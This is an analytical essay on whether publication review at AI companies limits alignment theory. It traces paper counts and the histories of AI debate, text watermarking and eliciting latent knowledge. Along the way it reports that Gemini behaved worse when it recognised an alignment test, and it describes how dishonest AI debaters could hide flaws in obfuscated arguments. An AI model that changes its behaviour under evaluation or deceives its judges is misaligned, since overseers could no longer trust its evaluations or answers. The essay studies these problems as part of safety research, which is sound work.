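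Contracts and caution discourage departing researchers from complaining about publication review in their resignation letters, which makes the problem look rarer than it is. If five researchers have complaints and four keep quiet to protect their shares or their next job, only one of the five letters will mention review. Other pressures at these companies make the problem look more common than it is. Nobody outside knows which effect is stronger, so counting resignation letters cannot reveal how common the problem is.

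Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of OpenAI staff working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16 that year. Those figures don't show why people left. He described them as "individually giving up", but that is second-hand evidence of their motives.

No theorist has yet publicly described taking a proof or a definition through the current review process at OpenAI or DeepMind. Christiano left OpenAI before the companies tightened their rules, and Irving left DeepMind more than a year before the Financial Times reported the company's six-month embargo. Ngo stayed at OpenAI until late 2024, but he was working on governance by then. Carlini and Brundage, who complained most directly about recent rules, work on security and policy.

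## What the companies' safety teams have published

No theorist has described submitting a proof for review under the current rules, but outsiders can count published papers, which list their dates and the authors' employers. If publication review had stopped a lot of alignment theory, Google DeepMind and OpenAI should have published less of it after tightening their rules. Several groups have counted the companies' safety papers, but none has given a total for theory, and most of the counts end before April 2025, when the Financial Times reported the embargo at Google DeepMind.

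### Safety papers before April 2025

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), a survey by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found 80 safety papers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind dated January 2022 to July 2024. The survey included a paper if the company had posted it on its website or if the first author worked at the company, and put each paper in the category that fitted best.

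| Category | Papers | Theory it could include |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | Debate, iterated amplification |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | – |
| Robustness | 10 | – |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | – |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Arguments about why AI systems might seek power |
| Honest AI | 3 | Methods for finding out what a model knows but does not say |
| Safety by design | 2 | Agent foundations, formal safety proofs |
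| Four other categories | 3 | – |

Theory is spread across several categories, so readers can't work out the total from these figures. A proof about debate would fall in the largest category, along with experiments on making chatbots more helpful. Agent foundations, which tries to define notions such as agency and optimisation exactly, falls under safety by design, which had only two papers from three companies in two and a half years. Delaney and colleagues excluded unpublished research and anything that companies had shared in a form other than a paper. Theorists often post their ideas on forums, so the survey probably missed more theory than experimental work.

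The survey gives a baseline from before the embargo became public, when foundational theory was already rare. Delaney and colleagues explained this by the companies' incentives. Foundational research is a long-term bet that attracts little public attention and is unlikely to improve current products. A company with no publication review would have had the same incentives. Delaney and colleagues expected foundational research to progress slowly unless governments, philanthropists or universities paid for it. They also predicted that companies would prefer methods that already worked, such as training on human ratings, to speculative ones such as debate.

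In a larger count covering five companies and six American universities, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Using keyword searches and a language model, they picked out 1,178 on safety and reliability and sorted them into eight categories, including alignment, interpretability, and testing and evaluation. No category is for theory, so a theoretical paper would probably count as alignment, along with practical work on making chatbots helpful and harmless.

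Many theoretical papers would not have entered the sample. A DeepMind paper was included only if its title or abstract contained a term such as "language model", "transformer" or "foundation model", and a proof about an idealised agent might contain none of them. For OpenAI and Anthropic, Strauss and colleagues also counted research posts on the companies' own websites, which makes comparisons with DeepMind uneven. They complain that companies favour "theoretical" research, by which they mean studies of models in isolation from real use, a definition that would cover most laboratory experiments.

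Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind, which they counted together with the rest of Google, published far fewer papers on generative AI in 2024 than in 2023. They suggested that the company might be holding papers back for competitive reasons, and that it had changed from a pure research laboratory into one with a major product. However, output also fell noticeably at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which have no such product to protect. Some of the decline may have another cause, such as a delay in adding recent papers to the database.

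The study's clearest sign of reshaping is in subjects that might embarrass a company. Strauss and colleagues divided credit for joint papers and counted 3,578 university papers and 1,527 company papers on generative AI, a ratio of a little over two to one. For papers mentioning misinformation and similar abuses, the counts were 53 and eight, a ratio of more than six to one. This fits the complaints about OpenAI's economic research, although Strauss and colleagues mainly blamed commercial incentives and a preoccupation with extreme risks. Such a preoccupation would, if anything, favour alignment theory.

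*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports that the share of papers with an industry author at five AI conferences peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then declined noticeably. The decline started well before the Financial Times reported the embargo. The figures cover only empirical papers, not theoretical ones.

### A count that runs to May 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, grades AI companies on safety in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index includes a yearly count of published safety research that continues past the Financial Times report. The count covers research that could plausibly help avert large-scale risks from misuse or misalignment, but not capabilities research or the reports that accompany new models.

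| Year | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13 | 7 | 2 |
| 2024 | 11 | 11 | 12 |
| 2025 | 9 | 20 | 9 |
| 2026, to the end of May | 7 | 8 | 5 |

DeepMind's total fell by only two papers in 2025, the year the embargo became public. In the first five months of 2026 the company published at a rate of about 17 a year, faster than in any of the three previous years. Part of that increase might come from a change in who compiled the list. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, kept it until July 2025, and the Future of Life Institute then extended it. The two may have judged borderline papers differently.

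An embargo would barely change yearly totals. Suppose a team finishes 12 papers a year and must hold three of them for six months. In the first year its total drops by one or two papers, because half of the embargoed ones come out the following year. After that the total returns to 12, even though the embargoed papers still come out six months late. DeepMind's drop in 2025 is about the size such an embargo would cause. But OpenAI's total fell by three in the same year, and a team that averages ten papers a year will often publish three more or fewer by chance.

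Safety research as a whole was growing quickly. An independent project used a language model to classify every paper accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences, and found 370 safety papers in 2024 and 744 in 2025. DeepMind's output hardly changed, so it fell behind the field's. Most of the growth came from researchers with no connection to the established safety organisations, so it is a poor guide to how much a settled company team should have produced.

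The same project suggests that theory is scarce outside the companies too. Of the 2,328 safety papers it found from 2019 to 2026, only 27 were about agent foundations, while 657 were about interpretability. Conferences are a poor place to look for theory, and we can't tell from these totals whether theory's share has changed. Still, they make it harder to blame secrecy for the small number of foundational papers from the companies.

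### Two years of work at Google DeepMind

*A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, by DeepMind alignment researchers Shah and Farquhar (2026), is a better source than any of these counts. It describes what the AGI Safety and Alignment Team had done since its previous summary in August 2024, a period that includes the months before and after the Financial Times report. It also mentions some of the work that the team had not published, which no count of papers can include.

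Several theoretical papers appeared in those two years. In *General agents contain world models*, team members proved that an agent competent at a wide range of tasks must have learned a model of its world. They also proved that an observer can work out parts of that model from the agent's behaviour, without assuming the agent is highly rational. Another paper introduced prover-estimator debate, a version of debate designed to stop a dishonest debater from hiding a flaw among many hard subproblems.

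The team also defined "opaque serial depth", which appears to be the measure of unwritten reasoning that Shah had told 80,000 Hours he expected to publish. The team has since applied it to DiffusionGemma, a model that generates text differently from most chatbots. Another paper proposed MONA, a training method that rewards a system for steps whose benefits an overseer can foresee, and removes the incentive to cheat through a series of steps that the overseer might not recognise as cheating.

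These papers show that DeepMind has no general ban on publishing alignment theory. They fit the guess that reviewers have little reason to object to proofs about idealised agents and judges. But Shah and Farquhar do not say when the authors finished each paper or what reviewers asked them to change. A summary of successes would also omit a proof whose publication reviewers had refused, unless the team wanted to draw attention to it.

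The team also published some results that were awkward for the company. It found in alignment tests that Gemini could behave worse if the model recognised it was being tested, because it took the exercise for a test of strategic skill. The team also reported mostly negative results from sparse autoencoders, an interpretability method in which it had invested heavily. Former staff had told the Financial Times that DeepMind was reluctant to release research that made Gemini look weak. The Gemini finding shows that such research can pass review, though the innocent explanation for the model's behaviour may have made it easier to approve.

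According to Shah and Farquhar, the team's oversight group has put most of its effort, particularly in recent months, into experiments with different forms of debate, which it has not yet published. They refer readers to a talk for the general approach. The team also helps develop safeguards against severe risks from Google's models, and most of that work is unpublished too. Shah and Farquhar give no reason in either case.

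The embargo may explain the gap in the debate work, because experiments that train language models through debate might well count as "strategic" research on generative AI. The experiments may also be unfinished or disappointing. In early 2025 Shah hoped that by the end of the year his team would show some form of debate beating strong alternatives on a realistic, difficult task. This was one of six goals, and he expected to meet four or five. The July 2026 summary cites no paper that meets this goal, which is consistent with the team still working on it. The public talk is also evidence against complete secrecy.

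Unpublished experiments may be a greater loss to theorists than unpublished proofs. The theory of prover-estimator debate is public, so anyone can check the argument. But if DeepMind's researchers have found, but not published, that trained debaters exploit a weakness its assumptions rule out, outside theorists don't know which assumption to replace. A company can therefore hinder later theoretical research even if it publishes all its theorems.

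The debate work also shows how easily paper counts mislead. Delaney and colleagues predicted in 2024 that companies would neglect speculative methods such as debate. DeepMind had in fact made debate experiments the main activity of its oversight group, but anyone who tested the prediction by counting papers would probably conclude that it had largely stopped doing them.

### The move towards Gemini

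The team has also changed what it works on. Shah and Farquhar write that it used to favour "more conceptual alignment approaches" that might still work for systems far beyond human ability. It avoided problems that mattered to Gemini at the time, because they took a lot of effort and seemed unlike the dangers of future systems. A newer group, Deep Alignment, now looks for projects whose lessons should carry over to later models, and works with the Gemini teams to put them into the product.

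They give three reasons for the change:

- Current models are probably similar enough to the first systems that could greatly accelerate AI research for progress on one to transfer to the other.
- Choices made now may shape later models. For example, a model's written reasoning may stay readable only if developers take care to keep it so.
- If timelines are short, a near-future version of Gemini might itself do much of the research on its successors, and that version would need to be aligned.

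These reasons match the explanation that shorter timelines draw researchers away from slow theoretical programmes, and none of them involves publication review. Company staff would be unlikely to blame reviewers in a public summary, but the reasons are specific and agree with what Shah told 80,000 Hours about needing people to implement obvious safety measures.

The change of topic might still lead to more secrecy. As the team moves closer to Gemini, more of its work falls under the rules that the Financial Times described. An outsider who noticed fewer conceptual papers and more unpublished research might blame secrecy for the decline in theory, when the change of topic had caused both the decline and the secrecy.

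The team still works on theory. Its causal alignment group hopes to develop its results on agents into a general theory of how to infer beliefs and goals from behaviour. It is also working on practical ways to measure how strongly a language model pursues goals.

### Sending projects to outside collaborators

A management rule from early 2025 gives another reason for theoretical research to move outside the company. In recruiting material for the team, Shah said he used to think its members should work on whatever seemed most important, but had come to favour projects that used one of DeepMind's advantages. The first is that the company can put research into practice, so a project qualifies if DeepMind will clearly want to use the result at some point. The second is access to a large company's resources, such as huge amounts of computing power, the weights of the best models, or confidential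 knowledge of how they work.

He changed his mind because he saw plenty of important work in both groups and did not think work outside them was much more important. Team members could still choose their own projects if they persuaded him that the work would do some good and found enough collaborators. But if someone proposed an important project that used neither advantage, he was now more likely to recommend doing it with outsiders.

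A lot of alignment theory would fail both tests. For example, a project to define what it means for an agent to accept correction needs no computing power or confidential information, and it may be years before anyone could build the definition into a product. Under Shah's rule, the company would probably tell the theorist that it was a good project for a collaboration with a university or a non-profit. The company would then publish less theory, even though no reviewer had refused a paper and no employee had avoided a topic for fear of refusal.

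The rule does not exclude all theory. Shah counted the team's work on debate and MONA among its steady, achievable projects, and both include theoretical research that DeepMind might later use in training. Theory furthest from any product is the most likely to leave.

About ten members of the team did a significant amount of mentoring, and in one year they supervised about 50 external researchers, who produced about 25 papers. By July 2026, Shah and Farquhar counted more than 70 externally advised pieces of work in two years. The Future of Life Institute lists only 20 papers for DeepMind itself in 2024 and 2025 combined, though it uses different criteria.

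It is unclear how much of this external work is theoretical. One route is MATS, which pairs new alignment researchers with mentors. According to the Future of Life Institute, DeepMind's mentors cover subjects such as AI control, scalable oversight (which includes debate), model internals and security. The institute does not mention agent foundations. Some theory that the company declines to do itself may therefore be missing from the mentoring programme too.

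If a project moved outside DeepMind, its lead author could probably discuss an unfinished argument more freely than a DeepMind employee could, although an employee who co-authored the paper would presumably still need approval. The lead author could no longer talk every day with DeepMind's theorists, and might have to find someone to pay their salary.

Outside projects also distort counts of company research. Delaney and colleagues looked mainly at the first author's employer, so a paper that a student led with a DeepMind mentor would usually not count as DeepMind's. In the independent classification of conference papers, DeepMind researchers co-wrote 107 safety papers but led only 42 of them. If DeepMind moved ten theoretical projects from staff to outside partners, a count by first author would fall by ten, while a count by any author's affiliation might not change.

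In February 2026, OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent researchers that the UK's AI Security Institute created. The money may help theorists more than a job at OpenAI would, because they can work without the company's confidentiality rules.

### Comparing the three companies

In the same recruiting material, Shah roughly compared the companies' output. He said that DeepMind and Anthropic had produced similar numbers of papers on AGI safety in 2023 and 2024, and that OpenAI had produced fewer. He thought that Anthropic probably had a much larger safety team than DeepMind. OpenAI's team had varied a great deal in size, but was probably about as large as DeepMind's before people started to leave OpenAI. On what he called a "very dumb baseline", DeepMind was therefore the most productive per person. He warned that a proper comparison would have to consider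 the quality of the papers and the amount of unpublished work, which outsiders can hardly estimate.

Shah was trying to attract applicants, but what he said is broadly consistent with the Future of Life Institute's list, which includes 24 papers from DeepMind for those two years, 18 from Anthropic and 14 from OpenAI. From January 2025 to May 2026, Anthropic led with 28 papers, followed by DeepMind with 16 and OpenAI with 14. This is what one would expect from Carlini's account of Anthropic's openness about safety research.

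Anthropic was also gaining staff. In the year to August 2026, 25% of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind went to Anthropic, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs, startups, new data show* (2026). Researchers who move publish their new papers under their new employer, so some of Anthropic's increase may be work that DeepMind would once have published, which would not be a loss to the field. Nobody has separated the safety researchers from the others in these figures.

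Companies also publish research on blogs, which makes their output even harder to compare. In *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, Finke looked at 86 posts from Anthropic's research blog, 59 from OpenAI's, and 233 papers from DeepMind's publication index, all from 2025 or earlier. A language model estimated from each title whether the item was about safety. The share of safety items had fallen at Anthropic, risen at OpenAI, and risen slightly at DeepMind. Finke cautioned that a post on a company's front page is very different from an entry in an index of papers.

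A reader then pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke had not included. Some of those posts argue for an approach instead of reporting an experiment. *Putting up Bumpers*, for instance, argues for catching misaligned models through continuous testing and several overlapping safeguards. The omission could account for at least part of Anthropic's apparent decline. The posts also show that at least one company lets its staff publish conceptual arguments informally, where counts of papers miss them.

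Another reader objected that DeepMind publishes a lot of unrelated science, which lowers safety's share of its output, while none of the three companies publishes most of its work on improving language models. A low share of safety papers may therefore mean only that a company is open about biology or physics. Finke also mentions that safety researchers at DeepMind seemed to have a harder time than others getting resources or permission to publish. Finke heard this from personal acquaintances and does not say whether any were theorists.

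Theoretical alignment research is hardest to identify in OpenAI's public record. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) tracks the frequency of certain words in 180 of the company's publications. "Policy" was most prominent between 2017 and 2019, "safety" and "risk" became prominent by the early 2020s, and "alignment" emerged more recently as a technical subject. The decline of "policy" began years before Miles Brundage resigned over limits on his research, so those limits cannot explain all of it. The rise of "alignment" doesn't show how much of the work was theoretical, because the word is used for both proofs and experiments.

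The technical post on the front page of OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog* describes LASER, a way to find the most useful data for testing a model's safety. LASER is an engineering tool and would not count as alignment theory. Two posts are too few to judge the blog by, but OpenAI has no public list of recent theoretical work to compare with Shah and Farquhar's summary.

### Data that would settle more

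Publication counts include only papers that researchers started, finished and got approved. They leave out ideas that theorists gave up because a refusal seemed likely. Measuring these losses would require an anonymous survey of current and former staff that recorded each person's field and asked which projects they had dropped and why. Asking university theorists the same questions would show how many ideas people drop when no company can refuse them. A register of proposed projects, with the reason each one ended, would be better than a survey because people forget the ideas they gave up.

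Papers can also become weaker during review, as Google's recommender paper did in 2020, and still count as full publications. Journalists could show that change because they had seen a draft. A fair study would compare first drafts with published versions for a random sample of papers and separate the reviewers' changes from the authors' own corrections.

The companies could measure delays most easily, because they already know when an author submitted a paper for review, when each reviewer replied and when the paper came out. They could publish the typical waiting time for theory, experiments and security research without revealing what any paper was about. The figures would need to exclude time that authors spent revising. They would also need to include papers still waiting or refused, because otherwise a company that approved easy papers in a week and held the rest for years would appear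 fast.

Outsiders could collect some of this evidence without the companies' help. Researchers mentored by DeepMind staff know when they finished a draft, and may know how long their co-authors waited for permission to put their names on it. DeepMind staff advised more than 70 pieces of outside work in two years, so even a short questionnaire would provide more dates than anyone has published. It would cover only collaborations, which reviewers might treat less strictly than internal research, but outsiders could use the answers to compare theoretical and experimental papers from the same mentors.

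## Three theoretical projects followed from start to publication

Paper counts don't show what happens to an idea between first draft and release, but outsiders can follow most of that process for a few theoretical projects because the researchers wrote publicly about their failures as well as their results. Work on debate started at OpenAI, and one of its inventors continued it at Google DeepMind and then at a government institute. An academic on leave at OpenAI devised a way to mark AI-written text. The Alignment Research Center, Christiano's non-profit, worked on getting AI systems to report what they know and didn't need a company's permission to publish.

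Outsiders know about these projects because they were published. If a company had stopped a similar project at the draft stage, outsiders could not trace it. These histories can show that theorists managed to publish in particular years and how others used the results, but not how much theory remained inside companies.

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems by having them argue against each other before a human judge. One debater's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's lies. All three authors worked at OpenAI.

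The complexity claim replaces the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, the usual standard for a practical program. Working alone, the program can solve the problems in the class P. If a debater gives it an answer with evidence to check, it can also solve problems in NP, such as Sudoku, whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. Each extra round lets one debater challenge what the other has just said. With polynomially many rounds, the program can solve the problems in PSPACE, but *AI safety via debate* proves this only for debaters who play perfectly. That condition is demanding because a debater might need exponentially many steps to find the best move.

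Other theorists quickly took up the published proposal. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) models the game formally and mentions a separate project that had already used debate to train an image classifier.

At OpenAI, Beth Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters. According to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), which reports a later experiment that built on theirs, the debaters mostly argued about simple but counterintuitive physics questions. Dishonest debaters found several ways to cheat, such as making an ambiguous statement and later claiming whichever meaning suited them. Barnes and Christiano's remedy was to save a copy of the AI debater when it made a statement, so that the opponent could question the copy later. In theory, this cross-examination rule raised the limit from PSPACE to NEXP, a class at least as large. But one kind of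 cheating survived every change to the rules, and Barnes and Christiano described it in *Debate update*, which they posted on a public forum in late 2020.

In an example of the obfuscated argument problem, a dishonest debater supports a false answer with an argument of 100 steps. One step is false, but neither debater knows which. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong, but can only say that each step has a 1% chance of being the false one. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 20% chance of finding the flaw, and would have to check 90 steps for a 90% chance. A judge with time to check that many steps would have little need for a debate.

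An honest argument of the same length can look almost identical. All 100 steps are true, but the dishonest opponent claims there is a mistake and says it can't find it. Whichever debater is lying, a judge who checks a random step will find it correct at least 99 times out of 100, and the debaters will still disagree about the rest.

Barnes and Christiano illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a huge product of two primes. A dishonest debater could argue that it has no prime factors by claiming that there are none smaller than some number X and none larger than X. At least one claim must be false, but the honest debater is not expected to know which, because a debater who always knew could find the factors by repeating the question with different values of X. Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would fool a real judge, who could learn that factoring is hard. They were more worried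 that they could build such arguments for every physics question they had been studying. To build one, they would pick a plausible sub-claim that had about a 50% chance of being true even if the main answer were wrong, assume it, and repeat.

The discovery sharply reduced the theoretical promise of debate. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters have realistic computing power, a judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA. Roughly, these are the conclusions for which a debater can write out a complete argument that a judge can check with the help of some random numbers. Researchers had originally hoped that debate could verify arguments far too long for anyone to write out.

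*Debate update* reports a failure at a company without offering a solution, and includes the researchers' argument diagrams and a list of their earlier mistakes. Irving, who had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind by then, commented on drafts, so unfinished theory passed between competitors. Readers joined the discussion after publication. One suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments at the start and quote each other's. The reply was that this works only when the argument is short enough to write out, which brings the method back to the complexity class MA. About 60 later posts and comments link to the page, the most recent from July 2026.

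Some of the discussion did stay private. *Debate update* acknowledges that Irving and others had raised the general difficulty years earlier, but a reader who followed a link to one of the older documents could not open it. Another reader looked for a promised follow-up on iterated amplification and asked whether it was still in a drafts folder. Company review may not have caused either gap, since theorists often leave documents locked and posts unwritten. Barnes was still at OpenAI in April 2021, when she explained debate in an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2021).

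The next advance came from DeepMind, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023). The original framework might require the honest debater to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. The paper's protocols let the honest debater always win with a polynomial number, even if the dishonest debater uses exponentially many. They also cover AI systems that behave partly at random, which the original framework did not.

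The paper is dated 27 November 2023. Google told researchers that year that its products would get the first use of AI findings, but the new rule did not prevent the theorem's publication. Irving left DeepMind in December, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues presented the work at a large machine-learning conference in 2024. Their slides still carry the words "Proprietary + Confidential", presumably left over from a company template.

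*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a forum post from June 2024, explains why doubly-efficient debate left the obfuscation problem open. An AI system may reach an answer by a short computation that only another AI system can follow. The same computation may be far too long for the system to produce in steps that a human can judge. The debaters then have to split the problem into parts, split one of those parts, and so on until they reach one a human can check. Each split gives a dishonest debater another chance to hide a flaw.

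Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras returned to this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Debater A, the prover, still splits the problem into parts. Debater B, the estimator, now only has to assign a probability to each part, rather than pick out the false one. A must then say which estimate is unreasonable.

In the example, B gives each of the 100 steps a 99% chance of being true. Neither debater knows where the flaw is, and nobody can give better estimates without knowing. If A disputes an estimate, A is guessing and should expect to gain nothing. B's estimates imply that about one of the 100 steps is false, so the judge has no reason to accept a conclusion that depends on every step. A's ignorance of the flaw used to protect the false argument, but now it prevents A from defending it. B's estimates only have to be good enough that a debater with A's computing power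 cannot tell them from the truth, a standard that cryptographers call computational indistinguishability.

The protocol assumes that an honest prover can find a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion survives small errors in the estimates. Suppose an argument has 100 independent steps, all true and all needed for the conclusion, and B gives each a 99% probability of being true. Multiplying 0.99 by itself 100 times gives 0.37, so the true conclusion looks more likely to be false. The errors are smaller in a simplified case in the paper, where B's error on each part is at most 1/q² and q is the number of parts. With 100 parts, the error is at most one in 10,000 for each part and 1% in total.

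It is unclear how often real arguments are stable. The honest arguments about physics that Barnes and Christiano wrote out were also long, and a mistake at any of many points could have undermined them. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater at the final step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. The 2025 theorem therefore makes progress on the problem but does not solve it.

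Prover-estimator debate came out about eleven weeks after the Financial Times reported DeepMind's six-month embargo. Shah and Farquhar count it among their team's publications, and the UK's AI Security Institute, where Irving was working by then, also presents it on its website. Nobody has said when the authors finished it, so it may have waited for approval. Having a co-author at a government institute may also have made it harder for DeepMind to hold the paper back, though this is a guess.

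Secrecy had little visible effect on the theory. Three years passed between the obfuscation post and the DeepMind protocol, but the problem was hard and its main investigators were changing jobs. OpenAI also remained interested in debate. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson recalls that its alignment team was most excited about debate when it recruited him in 2022. The team wanted to know whether famous theorems about weak verifiers and powerful provers could help people supervise a much stronger AI system. He saw an obvious difficulty in that those theorems apply to mathematical statements, and nobody knows how to write "this AI will be nice" as one.

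Because the proposal and its main flaw were public, the work could continue anywhere, and Irving could carry it on at DeepMind and then in government. If OpenAI had kept them as internal documents, he would have needed its permission to build on them, and Brown-Cohen and Piliouras might not have known there was a problem to solve. In a talk called *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman described the debate programme he and his colleagues were working on at Anthropic as a "fork" of these ideas. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) cites the 2018 proposal, a 2020 progress report by Barnes and Christiano, and both later protocols. The exception is DeepMind's recent experiments with trained debaters, which could test whether the stability assumption holds in practice but remain unpublished.

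### Aaronson's watermark

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, spent most of his career on quantum computing before starting a two-year leave at OpenAI in 2022. That autumn, before ChatGPT came out, he worked out how to watermark text from a language model. A watermark is a hidden statistical signal that lets someone with a secret key recognise the model's output.

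A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. It gives each possible next token a probability p, and a program then picks one at random according to those probabilities. In Aaronson's scheme, the program instead uses the secret key and the last few tokens to compute a number r between 0 and 1 for each possible next token. These numbers are pseudorandom, meaning that they look random to anyone without the key. The program then chooses the token with the largest r^(1/p).

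| Candidate | Probability p | Pseudorandom r | r^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| Token B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.48 |

Here the program chooses B, although the model gave A a higher probability. If r is truly random, a candidate's score falls below some number x with probability x^p, because this happens when its r falls below x^p. It follows that the program chooses A exactly 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, which matches the model's own probabilities. This is why Aaronson says the scheme does not make the text worse. He had to explain this repeatedly because most people expected a trade-off.

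Someone with the key can test a document by recomputing r for each token, without the prompt or the model's probabilities. The average is about 0.5 in ordinary text and higher in watermarked text, because candidates with a high r are chosen more often. A chosen token with probability p has an average r of 1/(1+p), which is 0.59 for A and 0.77 for B. If every choice were like this one, the overall average would be about 0.64, and 100 tokens would usually be enough to tell watermarked text from ordinary text. A token with probability 1 has an average r of 0.5, so it does not help detect the watermark.

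Aaronson has always acknowledged a practical weakness in the scheme. A student can remove the watermark by asking for an essay in French and putting it through translation software.

Aaronson's colleague Hendrik Kirchner implemented and tested the scheme at OpenAI. OpenAI did not keep the idea secret. In his August 2026 blog post *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, Aaronson says he gave many talks about it, including one at Anthropic, a direct competitor. Outsiders picked up the method from these talks. Jeremy Goldwasser's *Watermarking Notes* call it unpublished but explain how it works, citing a recorded talk and other people's papers.

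Aaronson never produced a paper of his own. He blames himself, writing that he "shirked" his duty. By the time he sat down to write, other researchers had absorbed the scheme and gone beyond it. He does not mention a refusal by OpenAI or any attempt to get approval. He is unlikely to be protecting the company, since he criticises other decisions by its leaders in the same post.

Without a paper from Aaronson, readers had to get proofs and explanations elsewhere. Fu (2024) notes in *Theory Proofs for Aaronson's LLM Water Mark Method* that Aaronson first presented the method in slides without proofs. Another group supplied proofs using some advanced probability, and Fu then wrote a simpler explanation for beginners. Aaronson had said in 2022 that a particular mathematical constant appears in the analysis. In 2026 a reader of his blog was still asking why, since there would now be no paper to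 look it up in, and another reader posted an explanation from ChatGPT.

Outsiders also found a problem with the scheme. Stanford CRFM's *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (July 2023) objected that Aaronson's scheme and a rival one systematically biased a model's output, and that readers could notice the bias for some prompts. The calculation above doesn't rule this out, because it assumes fresh random numbers for every choice. With a fixed key, the same run of words always produces the same values of r, so the scheme favours certain word combinations over others. Christ, Gunn and Zamir, three theorists outside OpenAI, designed a version whose output nobody can feasibly distinguish from ordinary output without the key. Aaronson calls this a substantial improvement. Another group, including his friend Boaz Barak, argued that under plausible assumptions no watermark can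 resist every attempt to remove it.

By October 2024, *A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models* (2024) had cited Aaronson's unpublished scheme as one of the works that started the modern field. Google DeepMind published its own system, SynthID, in Nature that year. SynthID chooses among candidate tokens by a kind of tournament with secret pseudorandom scores, and Aaronson considers it extremely similar to his proposal. The Nature paper distinguishes watermarks that preserve text quality from those that give up some quality to make detection easier. Google had a use for SynthID in its Gemini models, so publishing it was consistent with the company's rule of putting products first.

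Aaronson's real disappointment at OpenAI was that the company's leaders decided not to use the watermark. Their main reason was that customers might dislike it and move to a competitor that did not mark its text. This was a commercial decision and did not limit what he could say. Someone who knew only that OpenAI had an effective watermark and that no paper or product appeared might easily have blamed secrecy.

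Google did deploy a watermark, but outsiders have to apply to use the detector. Aaronson says Google has been stingy in granting access, which makes the detector of little use to professors who suspect their students of cheating. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it was watermarking Claude's text with a scheme based on SynthID, apparently to comply with European rules, and credited Aaronson. It plans to let anyone use its detector. The idea took four years to get from Aaronson's talks to Anthropic's product, and nothing about how the science was published explains the delay.

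This case is weaker evidence about ordinary company theorists. Aaronson had a university job to return to and a popular blog, so OpenAI had less power over him than over most staff. Watermarking is also at the edge of alignment theory. Some alignment colleagues told him they cared about stopping a superintelligence, not about term papers. He answered that watermarking raises the general question of whether anyone can mark an AI system so that its outputs are always recognisable.

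Aaronson's experience also supports another explanation for the scarcity of theory, which is that it is hard to work out what theorists can contribute. In his 2025 talk, he described recent progress in alignment as almost entirely empirical. After several years of looking for ways theorists could help, first at OpenAI and then at his university, he had a collection of promising problems but no systematic answer. Company publication rules cannot explain the difficulty he had at the university.

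### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano had left OpenAI by the time he published his next large theoretical project. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out a problem they did not know how to solve. They released the report online in December 2021, and the Alignment Research Center, in *ARC's first technical report*, recommended it as the clearest way to understand the group's work.

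The problem concerns an AI system that has information it doesn't report. Suppose a system guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show. Another part, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers people's questions. A thief might block the camera with a screen that plays a film of the diamond. The predictor's internal state may accurately represent this trick, but people watching the film would see nothing wrong.

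Trainers want the reporter to be a "direct translator", which answers questions using the predictor's information. They might instead get a "human simulator", which gives the answers a person watching the cameras would give. The two differ when the thief succeeds, but they give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened, and those are the cases people can use for training.

The researchers worked on this as a game in which one player proposes a way to train an honest reporter and the other describes a possible world where it would fail. In early 2022 they opened the game to everyone. Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for any proposal that survived all the known counterexamples. A proposal the organisers had not considered could earn $50,000 if it was promising enough or if defeating it required a new idea. The organisers agreed to comment on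 rough outlines, said they might post new counterexamples during the contest, and encouraged entrants to "ask dumb questions". Four people received a total of $11,000 for ideas that predated the contest.

For the first round, the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports 30 proposals from 25 people and $70,000 in prizes for eight of them. By the February deadline, the total had reached 197 proposals. Nobody won $50,000, but the center awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000.

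The organisers said that the number and quality of the entries surprised them, and that several contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples that were new to them. But most entrants explored approaches the organisers had already considered, and about 90% of the proposals fell into a small number of families. The organisers had underestimated how far different people's ideas would converge. They had also started months before the entrants, and the new material came from people they could not have chosen in advance. Both facts weaken the conclusion a company theorist might draw from the overlap, that three good researchers working in private can find most of what a crowd would find. One winner of $10,000 entered as "P" and asked to remain anonymous.

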